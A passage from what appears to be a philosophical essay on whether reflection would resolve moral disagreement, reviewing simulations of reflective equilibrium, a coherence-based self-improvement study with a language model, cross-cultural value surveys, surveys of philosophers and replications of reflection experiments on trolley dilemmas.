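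| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.984 | 0.950 | s2 kept |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.950 | s2 kept |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.973 | 0.975 | s2 kept |

So the weights do determine the verdict. The people in the second and last rows have the same commitments, know the same arguments and follow the same procedure. Both are in full equilibrium, but they reach opposite conclusions about the bystander.

In the third and fourth rows, by contrast, each person keeps s2 although giving it up would score higher by their own standards. They chose the three-verdict theory at the first step because it fitted their commitments so well, and from there they can improve only by changing the theory and the commitments at once. The shortfall view is right about these two people, since a more thorough search would change their minds, though it would not change the mind of the person in the last row.

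Whether the last row supports the underdetermination view depends on where the weights come from. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the method of reflective equilibrium might require particular weights, that the right weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might be free to choose. If the method requires particular weights, one of the two people has reasoned badly, but no one has established what those weights are. One could also count a person's weights among their starting commitments, so that the two people started in different places. Each would then have a single answer, provided their weights were precise enough. But in the last row, moving one hundredth of the total weight from faithfulness to systematicity makes it better to give up s2, and it is hard to believe that anyone's attitude to simple theories is that exact.

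A defender of the shortfall view can reply more strongly that the list of sentences is too short. Suppose we add a fifth sentence, Thomson's 1985 principle about redirecting threats without violating rights, and count it as implying s1, s2 and s3. A theory with this single principle accounts for everything, is as systematic as possible and reverses none of the initial commitments. It scores 1 whatever the weights are, and s2 survives. The question looked underdetermined only because nobody had thought of the right principle. But a new principle may have implications that its author comes to dislike, and adding those to the list could reopen the question.

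### Thousands of random structures

Four sentences chosen by a philosopher might not be typical, so Freivogel generated 13,000 structures at random, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. The sentences had no content. For each structure he drew two random sets of initial commitments, as if two people had started from different views about the same subject, which gave 26,000 starting points. Both people in a pair knew the same arguments and used the weights from the original trolley example.

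Freivogel counted only full equilibria, because disagreement between people who haven't finished applying the method isn't an objection to it. When there was a tie, the program followed every branch, so he could check whether the choice affected the final result. The process reached at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of the starting points (52%). Of those, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one full equilibrium. The other 23% led to several, so even intrapersonal convergence failed, since one person could start from the same point and reach different equilibria depending on how they broke ties.

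This figure probably understates the problem for real people. The artificial reasoner has access to every sentence and argument from the start, so the order of arguments can't affect its conclusions the way it affected Eric's. Ties are the only source of path dependence in the model.

Convergence between people was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both people had the same one. In the rest, the two people ended up with different views even though they reasoned faultlessly from the same arguments with the same weights. Under the other four settings of the weights, the share of pairs that agreed ranged from 15% to 34%.

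But people's views can become more similar without becoming identical. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. When both people reached a full equilibrium, their commitments were compatible in 7% of comparisons at the start and 31% at the end. Of the initially compatible sets, 83% stayed compatible, and 27% of the incompatible ones became compatible. On a scale where 1 means identical views, average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

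Part of the rise in compatibility comes from each person removing contradictions from their own views rather than from two people converging. Randomly drawn initial commitments often contradict one another, which makes them automatically incompatible with everybody else's, and reflection removes these contradictions. The rise in similarity is harder to explain this way, though it is also smaller.

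Freivogel thinks the main cause of the agreement is systematicity. There are only so many simple theories of a subject, so people who all want a simple one have fewer to choose from. The results fit this explanation. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, 57% of the final comparisons were compatible. When it had a weight of 0.10, only 23% were, and similarity hardly rose. This supports the shortfall view somewhat if good reasoning requires us to prefer simple moral theories. If that preference is optional, the people in the model agreed more because Freivogel had given them all the same preference.

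In a second study, he tested the fear that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. He took 30 random structures and started from every possible nonempty set of initial commitments. A person can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences, so there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 such sets. In a typical structure, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria, so reflection had eliminated most of the possible views.

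Even among the 22 that remained, in all 30 structures, each of the seven sentences was accepted by some equilibrium and rejected by another. There was no question on which all careful reasoners would agree. However, this result depends on including every possible starting point, however strange, much as Street's argument depended on including Caligula. When Freivogel looked at each starting point separately, only 8 of 30,879 simulations led to equilibria that disagreed in this way about every sentence. A person's starting point therefore rules out many conclusions, even when it doesn't determine exactly which ones they reach.

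### Meeting cases one at a time

Nobody considers every moral case at once. A philosopher might settle on a principle after thinking about the bystander case in the trolley problem, and only later encounter the footbridge case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built their model around this kind of sequence.

In the model, a case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. One feature might be whether the person who dies was already in danger. A principle consists of a model case and a number, called the tolerance. It accepts every case that differs from the model case in at most that many features. Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them. Ten people each work through the cases alone. When a case has no intuition, the person follows their principle. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, they can change the model case, change the tolerance, suppress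 the intuition, or come back to the case later.

Two people could start with the same principle and the same intuition, both follow the method correctly, and still end up disagreeing. Suppose both accept cases that differ in at most one feature from a model case, YYYYY, and both now feel that NNYYY, which differs in two, is acceptable too. One moves the model case to NYYYY and the other to YNYYY. Both changes are as small as possible and let in the new case. But the first person will now accept NYNYY and reject YNNYY, and the second will do the opposite.

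Baumgaertner and Lassiter made sure that all ten simulated people reached an equilibrium, then looked for conditions under which they would reach the same one. When people started with different principles, there were nearly as many equilibria as people. On average, even the best results with different starting principles were worse than the worst results with a shared one. People who started with the same principle still drifted apart, and they drifted further the more intuitions they had. Agreeing on which features mattered most made only a small difference. People who adjusted their tolerance stayed closer together than people who changed their model case, because there are fewer ways to adjust a tolerance than to change a model case.

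The groups came close to full agreement only when their members shared the same starting principle, ranking of features, number of intuitions, order of cases and habits for resolving conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say it would be very surprising if real people were so alike. They also tried making the intuitions less random, so that a case could seem acceptable only if it had a certain feature and unacceptable only if it lacked that feature. This increased agreement when few cases carried intuitions, but made no noticeable difference when more than about a tenth did.

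Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results seem to contradict Freivogel's, since reflection often pushed people apart in their model but brought them closer together in his. But the two studies start from different levels of agreement. Freivogel's pairs start with random commitments and disagree about a lot, so they have plenty of room to converge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's groups do best when everyone starts with the same principle, and people who agree completely can only diverge. The same method might therefore bring people who disagree about a lot somewhat closer together and also separate people who started out in agreement.

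One of their simplifications probably exaggerates the divergence. Once a person has accepted or rejected a case, the decision is permanent, and later changes to the principle have to respect it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule because it guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but someone using the method as Rawls described it could go back and change an early decision. A model that allowed this might show more agreement, though people might also take much longer to settle.

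Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that real communities that reach a shared equilibrium probably do so because their members influence one another. This is plausible, and it is another reason not to treat agreement as strong evidence for the shortfall view.

### Agreeing about justice and nothing else

Rawls came to think that free people would always hold different religious and moral doctrines. He hoped that they could still accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. He called this an overlapping consensus, but he didn't try to prove that one would form.

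In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) uses a version of Beisbart and colleagues' model to ask when citizens with rival doctrines would reach a consensus on justice. One sentence represents a conception of justice and others represent the doctrines. Citizens have the same sentences and arguments but reflect separately, and they count as having reached a consensus if all or most of them end up accepting the conception of justice. They change their view on only one sentence at a time. With just 20 sentences there are about 3.5 billion possible sets of commitments, more than any actual citizen could compare.

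Rawls assumed that a doctrine has to support the shared conception of justice, not just be consistent with it. Lohse thought this was worth testing, because someone whose religion says nothing about constitutions might still accept a conception of justice on its own merits. The simulations fit Rawls's assumption, although Lohse regards them as a benchmark because they are so simplified. If the assumption holds for real societies, whether citizens can agree about justice depends heavily on whether their different doctrines already lead to the same conception of it. Reflection could then reveal an agreement implicit in those doctrines. This is a modest version of the shortfall view, and it applies to the basic rules of a society even if the doctrines never converge.

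Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of Beisbart and colleagues' model, including the original, over a wide range of weights and starting points. They measured how often the process removed contradictions, found the highest score and reached a full equilibrium. They report that the results depend "crucially on the specifics of the simulation setup", and they couldn't draw any general conclusion about how well each version performs. The trolley example shows the same sensitivity on a small scale. Anyone who quotes a rate of convergence from these studies should therefore say which version and weights produced it.

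### Coherence without a list of arguments

In all of these models, somebody has to decide beforehand what implies what. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a definition of coherence that doesn't require this, and they connect it with reflective equilibrium. They start from a prior, which assigns probabilities to answers before anyone has settled on them. In their main application the prior is a language model that has learned from a large amount of text. A set of answers is coherent if each is easy to predict from the others. More exactly, when the prior obeys the laws of probability,

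coherence = log₂ P(all the answers together).

They illustrate this with sauces. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and no chance that they put it on only one. The remaining 70% is divided equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, one of which is mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. If you ask about burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, by 35% to 30%, and for fries ketchup beats mayonnaise by the same margin. But mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of only 17.5%, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both. Considering two questions together can reverse the answer we would give to each separately, just as the bystander was no longer permitted to turn the trolley once three verdicts were considered together.

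This approach could remove one kind of path dependence. In the ideal case, the product of the probabilities is the same whichever question comes first, so the most coherent set of answers doesn't depend on the order of the questions. This is only approximately true of real language models. But coherence is always relative to a prior. If Jane's prior links concern for hens with concern for dogs, and Eric's doesn't, their most coherent sets of answers may differ however long they search. Qiu and colleagues also show that a debate between two copies of a language model, each revising its case in reply to the other, is a way of searching for coherent answers. But Jane and Eric, unlike two copies of the same model, may not share a prior.

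The account provides evidence that making answers more coherent can make them more accurate. Qiu and colleagues had a small language model answer 100 school mathematics problems, then repeatedly revisit some of them with its other answers in view, without being told which were right. In the most successful setting, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, and on problems outside this set it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The shortfall view is correct for these problems, because the model already had the information it needed for better answers and further computation brought it out.

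They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They warn that this result concerns the worst case, and that another method might do better in typical cases. A more basic difficulty in applying it to values is that moral philosophers disagree about whether ethics has an answer key, as school mathematics does. If we used majority opinion as the key, a good prior would help us predict what the majority thinks, but Jane may think the majority is wrong about hens.

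### From seven sentences to a moral outlook

Simulations with meaningless sentences can refute the general claim that consistent reasoning from shared arguments must always lead to one answer. A single counterexample is enough, whatever its sentences mean, and Freivogel's simulations contain thousands of them.

We can't infer from these rates that 27% of real moral disagreements would disappear if people thought for long enough. Freivogel's program drew its arguments at random, while the connections between real moral judgments presumably have some pattern, such as a common concern with harm. It also drew people's commitments at random, so a person who approved of torture would have been as common as one who opposed it. Real people live in the same world, learn from one another and have similar needs, so they probably start closer together. In Freivogel's results, simulated people who started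 closer together also tended to finish closer together.

It isn't clear whether larger models would show more agreement or less, though Freivogel expects less. A detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle, which concerns how to act on uncertain threats, involved more than a hundred sentences. That allows at least 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments and many more opportunities for ties. But extra sentences can settle a question too, as the fifth sentence did in the trolley example. Beisbart and colleagues also didn't model how people hold some commitments much more firmly than others. If the person with commitments a to e had been certain of b and only faintly inclined towards d, there might have been no tie.

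All of these omissions concern the starting points. A program can work out where people with given commitments would end up, but not which commitments people have, how firmly they hold them, or how much Jane's overlap with Eric's.

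## Surveys and history of moral agreement

Real people don't start with random commitments, as the simulated people did, and anthropologists and survey researchers have collected a good deal of evidence about where they do start. Repeated surveys and historical records can also show whether moral views have converged over time. This evidence doesn't directly show what people would think after long reflection, because few survey respondents have reflected at length on the questions. So when people agree or disagree, we have to ask how they came to hold their views.

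### Shared values, different strengths

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry regards morality as solutions to problems that arise wherever people cooperate. His theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, showing respect, dividing things fairly, and leaving other people's property alone. Curry and two colleagues tested this prediction against anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, the descriptions almost always mentioned the predicted behaviour and presented it as good.

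If so, real people start much closer together than Freivogel's simulated ones. But two societies could approve of all seven kinds of behaviour and still disagree about what to do when two of them conflict, because the societies rank the seven differently. If your brother steals a neighbour's hen, for example, family loyalty is a reason not to report him, and respect for property is a reason to do so. The list may also be incomplete. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that Curry's theory neglects disgust, which plays a part in rules about purity.

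Studies of dilemmas test how people rank values that conflict. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied. For example, visitors from a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they were not representative of their countries' populations.

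The trolley cases produce a similar pattern. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People in different countries ranked the dilemmas in the same way, and were more willing to turn the trolley than to push the man off the footbridge. But their willingness to make the sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

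*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that, in typical samples, about four-fifths of people would turn the trolley and about half would push the man off the footbridge. It also reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua. Everyone Thomson had informally asked about the footbridge said that pushing was impermissible, which made a deeply divided question look settled.

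So people can agree that pushing is worse than turning and still disagree about whether pushing is wrong. Similarly, Jane and Eric agree that cramped cages are worse than roomy barns but disagree about which conditions are acceptable.

Awad and colleagues found that people rejected sacrifices more often in countries with low relational mobility, where it is harder to leave old relationships and form new ones. They suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone shows others that you are a trustworthy partner, which matters more if you can't easily find new friends. If this is right, part of the difference between countries comes from social circumstances and could have arisen without anyone reasoning about it. We still wouldn't know whether that part would remain if people reflected on their views.

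### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people about their values since 1981. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, reviews an analysis of 40 questions asked throughout this period, covering about 400,000 people in 76 countries. For each question, the analysts measured how far apart the countries' average answers were. Between 1981 and 2022, this spread grew by 28% across all 40 questions. It grew by 42% on whether children should learn obedience, and more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

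More countries joined the survey over time, which could have increased the spread even if nobody's values had changed. But the spread also grew among countries that took part repeatedly. Most of the growth came in the earlier decades, and it has since slowed.

Values can diverge even when they change in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average Canadian rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74, while the average in Hong Kong rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. A defender of the shortfall view could say that Hong Kong is on the same path as Canada and will catch up. This is harder to say about Australia and Pakistan, where the share of people who thought obedience was an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

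An earlier study, Kaasa and Minkov's *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (2020), found a more mixed pattern. It compared about 28,000 people in 18 countries in the late 1990s with about 30,000 in the same countries in the early 2010s. Countries diverged on homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide, although acceptance of all four grew. Their differences on the importance of religion, work and family stayed about the same. But they converged on the qualities parents want in children, including obedience, where the longer analysis found divergence. The two studies covered different countries and years, so their conflicting results on that question are a weak basis for a general conclusion. Both found that countries have diverged on the most disputed moral issues.

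Other researchers have measured the direction of change rather than the spread. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites a finding that 39 of 53 countries moved towards more individualistic values between 1960 and 2011. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about everyday behaviour, such as singing in a library or arguing on a bus. In the 26 societies with comparable answers from 20 years earlier, people had generally become more tolerant, but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Many societies have therefore changed in similar ways, but their values aren't necessarily converging, as Canada and Hong Kong illustrate.

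Talhelm suggests that modernisation sometimes gives people more resources to act on values they already have. Rice farming in China required villages to share water and labour, which may have made people in rice regions more collectivistic than people in wheat regions. In the census data he cites, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. If modernisation made everyone alike, the correlation should have fallen as China grew rich. Incomes had grown slightly faster in the rice regions, so the wheat regions had not simply modernised more.

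We would expect this if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that people with more power want increasingly different things. But the seed model is about what people do with money and freedom. They could act on their values more fully without having thought any harder about them.

Education may not be a better stand-in for reflection, because it is associated with Western values in particular. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed World Values Survey answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to those of Americans, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). Higher education did not bring people's values closer to those of China, Russia or India, and neither income nor social status had the same association with Western values.

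Someone who thinks that Western values are correct could take this as evidence that better reasoners discover them. Muthukrishna instead attributes it to school systems around the world, which still reflect their Western origins and pass on values along with knowledge. The survey results fit both explanations. It would help to study people who had spent just as long in schools with a Confucian or Islamic tradition. If they also moved towards Western values, that would be some evidence for the first explanation, although they could have picked up the values elsewhere.

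### Ignorance, self-interest and bias

Moral realists have usually attributed moral disagreement to people's ignorance of the facts, self-interest, or bad reasoning. Richard Boyd thought that agreement on non-moral questions "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral issues. David Brink likewise held that many moral disagreements depend on factual ones.

Aristotle's defence of slavery is a popular example. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood argues that it rested on the false belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their own interest. If Wedgwood is right, Aristotle could have corrected his view without changing any of his basic values. This explanation is similar to the shortfall view, since reflection includes taking in new information.

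Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, doubts that factual mistakes explain many of the disagreements people care about most. For example, Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. His complaint was that Jews denied the divinity of Christ, which they did. By "human" he meant something like "deserving of moral respect", so his apparent mistake about biology was a moral judgment.

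People who give a purely factual reason for a view may actually hold it for a different reason. We saw that better evidence about deterrence could settle a dispute over the death penalty between people who care only about deterrence. But Smyth bets that you wouldn't change your mind about executions if the other side turned out to be right about deterrence. Supporters often feel that murderers deserve to die, opponents are often moved by compassion, and both turn to the statistics later to justify their views.

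Smyth attaches numbers to this. Suppose gut feeling explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual reasoning explains the other 25%. If we pick two opposed beliefs independently, the chances are

- both rest on gut feeling: 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%
- both rest on factual reasoning: 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%
- one of each: 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 38%.

So correcting factual mistakes would be certain to resolve only about 6% of disagreements, although it would also resolve some of the mixed ones. The 75% is an illustration based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments. The calculation also assumes that the two people's beliefs are independent, which they probably aren't. It shows how quickly the factual explanation weakens if Haidt is roughly right, but it doesn't measure how much disagreement is factual.

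If Smyth is right, ignorance of the facts explains less of the disagreement than Boyd hoped. But a person who judges by gut feeling and finds reasons afterwards hasn't reasoned very well. So a defender of the shortfall view can give up the claim that Jane and Eric lack facts and still argue that they have done very little reasoning so far.

### Honor and the innocent man

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for disagreements that none of these explanations fits. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes their two main examples.

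The first comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on cultures of honor, in which a man must answer an insult with violence or lose his reputation. Such cultures tend to arise where people own valuable livestock and the law can't protect it, and they can persist long after those conditions change. Nisbett and Cohen found that white Southerners in the United States were more likely than white Northerners to call violent retaliation for an insult "extremely justified". They also had employers consider fictitious job applicants, including one who had killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, and another who had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated them alike.

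Doris and Plakias considered the usual explanations for the disagreement. Northerners and Southerners seemed to agree about what counts as an insult, and no obvious religious difference explained their views. It was hard to see how being quick to shoot served Southerners' economic interests, and neither group showed any sign of being irrational. Doris and Plakias concluded that the disagreement would probably survive in ideal conditions.

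Their other example resembles Foot's case of the judge. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where the authorities framed an innocent man for murder to prevent a riot. The Americans tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would cause pain. Since the town was imaginary, neither group had anything to gain from its answers.

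Critics have questioned how deep these disagreements go. Southerners might be readier to forgive violence without thinking it right. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they too thought something bad had happened to him. Perhaps both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony and differed only in how they weighed the two. But the underdetermination view predicts this kind of disagreement, because people may share values and still have no principle that determines how to weigh them against each other.

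Fitzpatrick's own reply is that the respondents had not reflected. He relies on a model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which children absorb the norms of their group automatically and later apply them without noticing. In this model, conscious moral reasoning is a separate process that most people seldom use. On this account, the answers of Southerners and Chinese students are "the input, rather than the output" of reflective equilibrium. Doris and Plakias showed that people can disagree without ignorance or obvious bias, but not what happens when people examine the norms they grew up with.

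Stich thinks the same model predicts that disagreement would survive reflection. If people in different cultures absorb different norms, they will start from different judgments, and reflection will mostly refine those judgments. Fitzpatrick answers that coherence takes much more than removing contradictions. A Southerner would have to reconcile his views on honor with everything else he believes, including his beliefs about psychology and what a person is. He might also have to seek out experiences that challenge him, such as reading novels or befriending people who disagree with him. This could change his views a great deal.

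Fitzpatrick says nobody has described reflective equilibrium precisely enough to tell whether it would bring Southerners and Northerners to agree. In Freivogel's more precise model, reflection ruled out most views but usually left two people with different ones. This gives some support both to the idea that disagreement comes from too little computation and to the idea that values are underdetermined.

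The same argument weakens the evidence from agreement. If people in 60 societies approve of fairness because they absorbed the norm as children, their agreement doesn't show that reasoning leads to fairness. It could still support the shortfall view, because people who start with similar enough values may be able to resolve their remaining disagreements by reasoning.

### People who reflect for a living

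If the problem with surveys is that respondents haven't reflected, we should survey people who have. Moral philosophers spend years learning the arguments, and many have considered the same cases. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 philosophers of all kinds for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. When asked what makes actions right, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (which emphasises duties and rules), 31% consequentialism, and 37% virtue ethics (which starts from the character of a good person). Respondents could choose more than one theory.

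They agreed more about some verdicts. In the bystander case, 63% would turn the trolley and 13% would not. In the footbridge case, 56% would not push the man and 22% would. About 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. But like Jane and Eric, they disagreed about eating meat. About 48% thought eating meat was permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 26% would allow only animal products such as eggs and milk, and 18% would not allow those either.

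In a similar survey of 931 philosophers in 2009, 26% favoured deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, and the rest gave some other answer. In the bystander case, 68% would have turned the trolley and 8% would not. The 2020 survey covered a wider group and handled multiple answers differently, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. The surveys show no sign that philosophers were approaching agreement on a theory, although they were only eleven years apart.

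Philosophers' agreement is also hard to interpret. A far smaller share of them would push the man than in typical samples of the public. Studying the case may reveal what is wrong with pushing him, but students may learn which answer their teachers expect, or people who would push him may be less likely to become philosophers. The politics of universities could partly explain philosophers' agreement about capital punishment. They are also still far from ideal reasoners, since the order in which they read cases affects their judgments.

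Even so, their disagreement is harder to explain away than the public's. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, sets out why it troubles realists. Moral philosophers have more time than almost anyone to learn the facts, look for bias and imagine how others live. If they still disagree, it is less plausible that disagreement comes from laziness or ignorance. One can then argue as follows:

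1. If people who are as well informed and as good at reasoning as you disagree with you, you should suspend judgment.
2. Excellent philosophers disagree about most controversial moral questions.
3. So we should suspend judgment about most controversial moral questions.

Sampson replies that excellent philosophers also disagree about the first premise. By the premise's own standard, we should suspend judgment about it, so we can't use it to support the conclusion. Some defenders try to exempt the premise from its own rule or say that it is obviously true, but other good philosophers dispute both responses.

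This reply may show that people are entitled to keep their moral beliefs, but it doesn't explain why the philosophers disagree, which we need to know to choose between the shortfall and underdetermination views. Sampson also notes that philosophers hardly disagree about whether pain is bad or whether someone's skin colour is a reason to harm them. This suggests that trained reflection leaves at most some moral questions open.

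Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, reviews the many arguments from disagreement and concludes that disagreement itself has almost no weight against moral realism. The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, but there may still be a truth about slavery that the Greeks got wrong. A subtler argument is that differences in ways of life explain moral disagreement better than differences in how well people perceive moral truth. Enoch answers that other explanations are easy to find: moral questions are complicated, people reason imperfectly, and their interests influence their beliefs.

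Smyth objects that if bias and upbringing are so powerful, they have probably shaped Enoch's moral beliefs as well. A realist who explains the Greeks' error this way needs some reason to think that we escaped it. Enoch's explanations show that we should expect actual people, including philosophers, to disagree whether or not more reasoning would end the disagreement, but they do not show that it would.

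### How slavery lost its defenders

Michael Smith's prediction that fully rational people would agree rested partly on history. He pointed out that people had once been just as divided over slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as they are over today's moral questions, and that moral argument had helped to end those divisions. He reasoned inductively that since argument has settled hard questions before, we can expect it to settle more of them.

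Agreement about one practice could be an accident, so realists also appeal to the overall pattern. Brink argues that when people have thought carefully about practices such as slavery, almost all of them have moved from approval to disapproval, and hardly anyone has moved the other way. If reflection were a random walk, as Wei Dai feared, we would expect people to move in both directions. Michael Huemer adds that people have turned against many practices over the centuries, including torture, conquest and racial segregation as well as slavery. He thinks the simplest explanation is that these practices are wrong and people gradually noticed.

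In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but objects that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Good speakers can persuade an audience with bad arguments. People also dislike standing out. In a 1936 experiment, Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. Their estimates of the movement differed widely when they were alone, but converged when they had to report them in front of one another.

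Power can produce agreement without any argument. From the seventh century, non-Muslims under Islamic rule had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Danish nobles in the tenth century could gain wealth and political security by becoming Christian. Their descendants grew up with the new norms and no longer needed an incentive. Trade and advertising, rather than reasoning, have led people all over the world to wear the same brands of shoes. Sometimes people may also want agreement for its own sake, as a football team needs everyone in the same colour but doesn't much care which.

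Huemer could say that such accidents explain individual cases but not a trend that has lasted for centuries. Hassan answers that one underlying cause could produce the whole trend. Shaun Nichols argues that norms survive better when they fit people's emotions. If most people feel distress at others' suffering, norms against cruelty will tend to outlast norms that permit it. Nietzsche thought ideals of equality spread because they protect the weak, who are the majority. Either explanation would predict change in a consistent direction even if there were no moral facts.

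Hassan says that the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine the realist argument. That seems too strong, because Smith needs reasoning to be the best explanation of the trend, and listing rival explanations doesn't show that any of them is better. But it does show that Smith and Huemer can't infer from agreement that people reasoned well without looking at how they changed their minds. In the United States, for example, slavery ended through a civil war, and many Americans who later condemned it had grown up where it was already illegal.

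Nichols's explanation also has different implications for realism and the shortfall view. If people everywhere have similar emotions, and careful reflection makes them give those emotions more weight, they could converge through good reasoning even if there were no moral facts. Evidence against the shortfall view would instead show that people converged without reflecting, because someone conquered them or they copied their neighbours.

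Smith's induction also depends on which disputes we count. Slavery comes to mind because its defenders have almost disappeared, whereas people still argue about abortion and euthanasia. A fair test would take a list of moral disputes from, say, 1800 and count how many have ended, how many continue and how many have grown worse. The World Values Survey provides something like this for the last 40 years, and the countries it covers are now further apart on several of the most disputed issues.

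Historians could test whether arguments turned people against slavery by looking for people who came to oppose it even though they profited from it and their neighbours approved of it. If many of them changed their minds after hearing arguments, and few people with nothing to gain were argued into supporting slavery, conformity and self-interest would be poor explanations of the change.

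## Experiments in which individuals think longer

Psychologists can test on a small scale whether reflection changes moral judgments. They randomly assign people to reflect more or less before judging a moral case, then compare the two groups' answers. Historians can't run this kind of experiment on past debates such as the one over slavery.

Most of these experiments report averages, but the shortfall view is about how far apart people end up. Suppose everyone in a room rates shoving the heavy man off the footbridge from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), thinks for an hour, and raises their rating by one point. The average has moved, but any two people still disagree as much as before.

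To see whether people became more alike, we need the spread of their answers. If σ is the standard deviation of a set of ratings, two people picked at random typically differ by about √2 × σ. (This is a root-mean-square average, which gives large gaps extra weight.) For a yes-or-no question to which a share p of people answer yes, the chance that two people disagree is

2p(1 − p).

The chance that two people disagree is highest, at 50%, when opinion is evenly split. If the share who would shove the man rises from 20% to 40%, that chance rises from 32% to 48%. Reflection can therefore increase disagreement even when it moves people in the same direction.

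### Puzzles before dilemmas

The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save five are mostly following an automatic emotional reaction, while people who accept the sacrifice have mostly reasoned about harms and benefits. If he is right, more reasoning should make people more utilitarian, and their disagreement about the footbridge case might be a shortfall of computation.

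Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Some people took the test before judging three dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and others took it afterwards.

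People who did the puzzles first rated the sacrifices 3.77 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.25 for the others. The difference was barely significant among the 92 people analyzed (p = 0.05). It was 0.43 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 1.2 points. Two people in the same group would therefore typically have differed by about 1.7 points, more than three times the difference between the group averages.

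Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, describes two failed attempts to repeat the result, by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and by Fereday in 2019, and reports a third. Pereira used mostly new puzzles, because many people who take online surveys already know the old ones, and excluded participants who weren't paying attention.

| Study | People analysed | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first |
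|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

None of the three later differences is statistically significant, and two are in the opposite direction from the one expected. Their average, weighted by sample size, is about 0.02 points. In Attie and Knobe's study, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.52 when the puzzles came first and 1.50 when they came second, so doing the puzzles first didn't bring people's ratings closer together either.

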